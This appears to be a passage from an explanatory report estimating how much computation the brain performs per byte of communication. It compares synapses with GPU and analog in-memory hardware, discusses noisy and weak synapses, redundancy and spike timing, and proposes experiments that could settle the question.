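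In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone's best guess is 10 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. He can imagine a synapse with dozens of internal states, whose response depends on its recent spikes, the chemicals around it and how recently a spike travelled back through the dendrite. He would find thousands of FLOP per arriving spike very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. Slow changes to a synapse's weight add little, since a computer can spread the calculation over many spikes.

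Much of the difference in FLOP per byte between the brain and the V100 arises because the V100's memory traffic includes weights, while axons carry only spikes. If the brain had to fetch a one-byte weight for every spike arriving at a synapse, it would move about 10^14 bytes a second, so 10^15 FLOP/s would amount to only 10 FLOP per byte. That is a tenth of the V100's ratio, whereas counting only axon traffic gives the brain a ratio 100 times the V100's. Applying the V100's ratio to axon traffic alone therefore mixes two ways of counting bytes.

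Engineers can also build machines that keep weights in place. In an analog in-memory chip, a grid of wires has a small adjustable resistor at each crossing, and the resistor's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each resistor passes a current equal to its voltage multiplied by its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on the shared wire, so the chip multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step.

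As in Kung's case of a matrix held in local memory, only the inputs and outputs cross the edge of the grid. If each input and output is one byte, an idealised grid with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 256 operations per byte, and one with 10,000 of each would match the brain's 10^4. The ratio rises with the number of connections per input, as the brain's does with the number of synapses a spike reaches. The arithmetic is imprecise because the resistors vary and the currents are noisy, but synapses are also variable and noisy.

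Putting memory close to the arithmetic circuits does not by itself raise the ratio of computation to communication if the weights still count as traffic. The Cerebras chip's ratio is low, about 6 FLOP per byte, because it counts data moved the short distance from the memory beside its processors. Counting only the data that enter and leave the chip would give a much higher ratio for the same calculation.

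Separating memory from computation can also create extra operations. Marblestone notes that a conventional computer has to locate, address and update each stored value, while in the brain a spike arrives where the weight already is. A program that imitates the brain's layout may perform many operations that the brain does not. This is a reason to expect even an accurate simulation to require more computation than the brain usefully performs.

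### Noise, weak synapses and repeated messages

Much of the activity that spikes trigger in the brain may be of little use, in which case the ratios in the table are too high. Many synapses are unreliable. According to a textbook that Carlsmith cites, the chance that a spike causes a given release site to release any neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10 per cent to more than 90. If the average were 10 per cent, nine out of ten spikes arriving at a synapse would have no effect there. At one FLOP for each arrival that had an effect, a spike reaching 1,000 synapses would account for 80 FLOP per byte, slightly less than a V100's ratio.

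Whether this reduces the computation needed depends on the purpose of the randomness. The brain can make a connection reliable by giving it more release sites, so Carlsmith suspects that unreliable synapses are mostly a way to save resources. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complex ways. Imitating the randomness would take little computation in any case. Christiano expects that simulating ten packets of neurotransmitter, each with its own chance of release, could take about as much energy as one FLOP.

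Most synapses may also be too weak to matter much at any given moment. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90 per cent of a neuron's excitatory synapses have a negligible effect on the voltage in its cell body. Leaving them out of a model would reduce the number of arrivals to process by a factor of up to ten. Multiplying this by the tenfold reduction for unreliable release would be wrong, because frequent failures may be what makes a synapse look weak. Beniaguev also suggests that weak synapses are a reserve that can strengthen when the animal has to learn something. A model without them might perform familiar tasks well but be worse at learning new ones.

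Neurons may also carry duplicate information. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone says that much of neuroscience treats groups of neurons as redundant representations of a smaller number of quantities. If 100 neurons carried noisy copies of one value, averaging them would reduce the noise tenfold, but a computer could store the value once. Multiplying the traffic of all 100 neurons by a fixed ratio would then overestimate the computation by a factor of up to 100. It is unclear how common such duplication is, since Zheng and Meister found little evidence that it accounts for most of the brain's traffic.

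The precise timing of spikes may matter less than the estimate of ten bits per spike implies. Carlsmith describes a simulated brain network in which altering one spike among millions reorganised all the activity within half a second. Random processes constantly shift spikes in real brains, which keep working anyway, so the exact pattern is probably not essential everywhere. If a neuron fires once a second and its timing matters only to the nearest tenth of a second, a spike carries 3.3 bits instead of ten. Predicting its spikes to the millisecond, as Beniaguev's network had to, would then be a needlessly strict test.

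In some small circuits, complicated biology produces simple results. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach generate the rhythms that move its muscles. In simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this type of circuit, very different settings could produce similar rhythms, so copying the function does not require copying every detail. In locusts, one neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use its dendrites and cell body to calculate logarithms, add and multiply, which a computer can do directly.

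These examples may not be typical, because scientists have had most success with circuits whose inputs and outputs are easy to identify. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, also warns that some of the apparently unnecessary biology lets the circuit move smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models cannot do. Marblestone still thinks the whole brain might resemble this circuit, with fairly understandable fast computation and elaborate machinery to keep it stable.

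He also suggests that the brain may need most of its neurons for learning, and that a much smaller program might perform a skill equally well once the brain has learned it. Useful computation per bit could then be high while someone is learning to drive and low when she drives years later, even if her neurons fire at the same rate both times.

### Experiments that could separate the two cases

Evidence from living neurons would be more informative than another model that imitates the same simulation. Experimenters can use light to release neurotransmitter at one synapse after another in a slice of brain tissue, but this is far from a full pattern of input. If they could deliver known patterns to thousands of synapses at once, they could check whether the detailed simulation is accurate and how large a model is needed to imitate the real cell.

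Needing a large model to imitate a neuron would still not prove that the neuron does much useful computation. Beniaguev and his co-authors propose a more direct test, which is to train the artificial network that imitates a neuron on a useful task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and then try to transfer the solution to the detailed simulation of the cell. The thesis describes a first attempt with a much easier task, in which the neuron should respond when exactly one of two inputs is active, and discusses technical difficulties. Carlsmith says that success on tasks thought to require very large networks would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out important abilities. Christiano is very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could recognise digits.

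Researchers could also compare networks of complicated artificial neurons with networks of simple ones, using the same total FLOP/s for both. If the complicated neurons performed no better on a wide range of tasks, Christiano's reply would gain support. If the simple networks needed 1,000 times as much arithmetic to match them, that would be evidence that complicated neurons are worth the computation they use, and real neurons might then do far more computation per bit than a count of synaptic events suggests.

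Testing the opposite possibility, that the useful computation per bit is lower than the table suggests, would require interfering with a working brain. Experimenters could shift an animal's spikes by several milliseconds, or silence its weakest synapses, while it performed a task. If its performance did not change, a computer could ignore those details for that task. They would also need to test how well the animal learned something new, because it may need weak synapses to learn a new task even if they contribute nothing to a familiar one.
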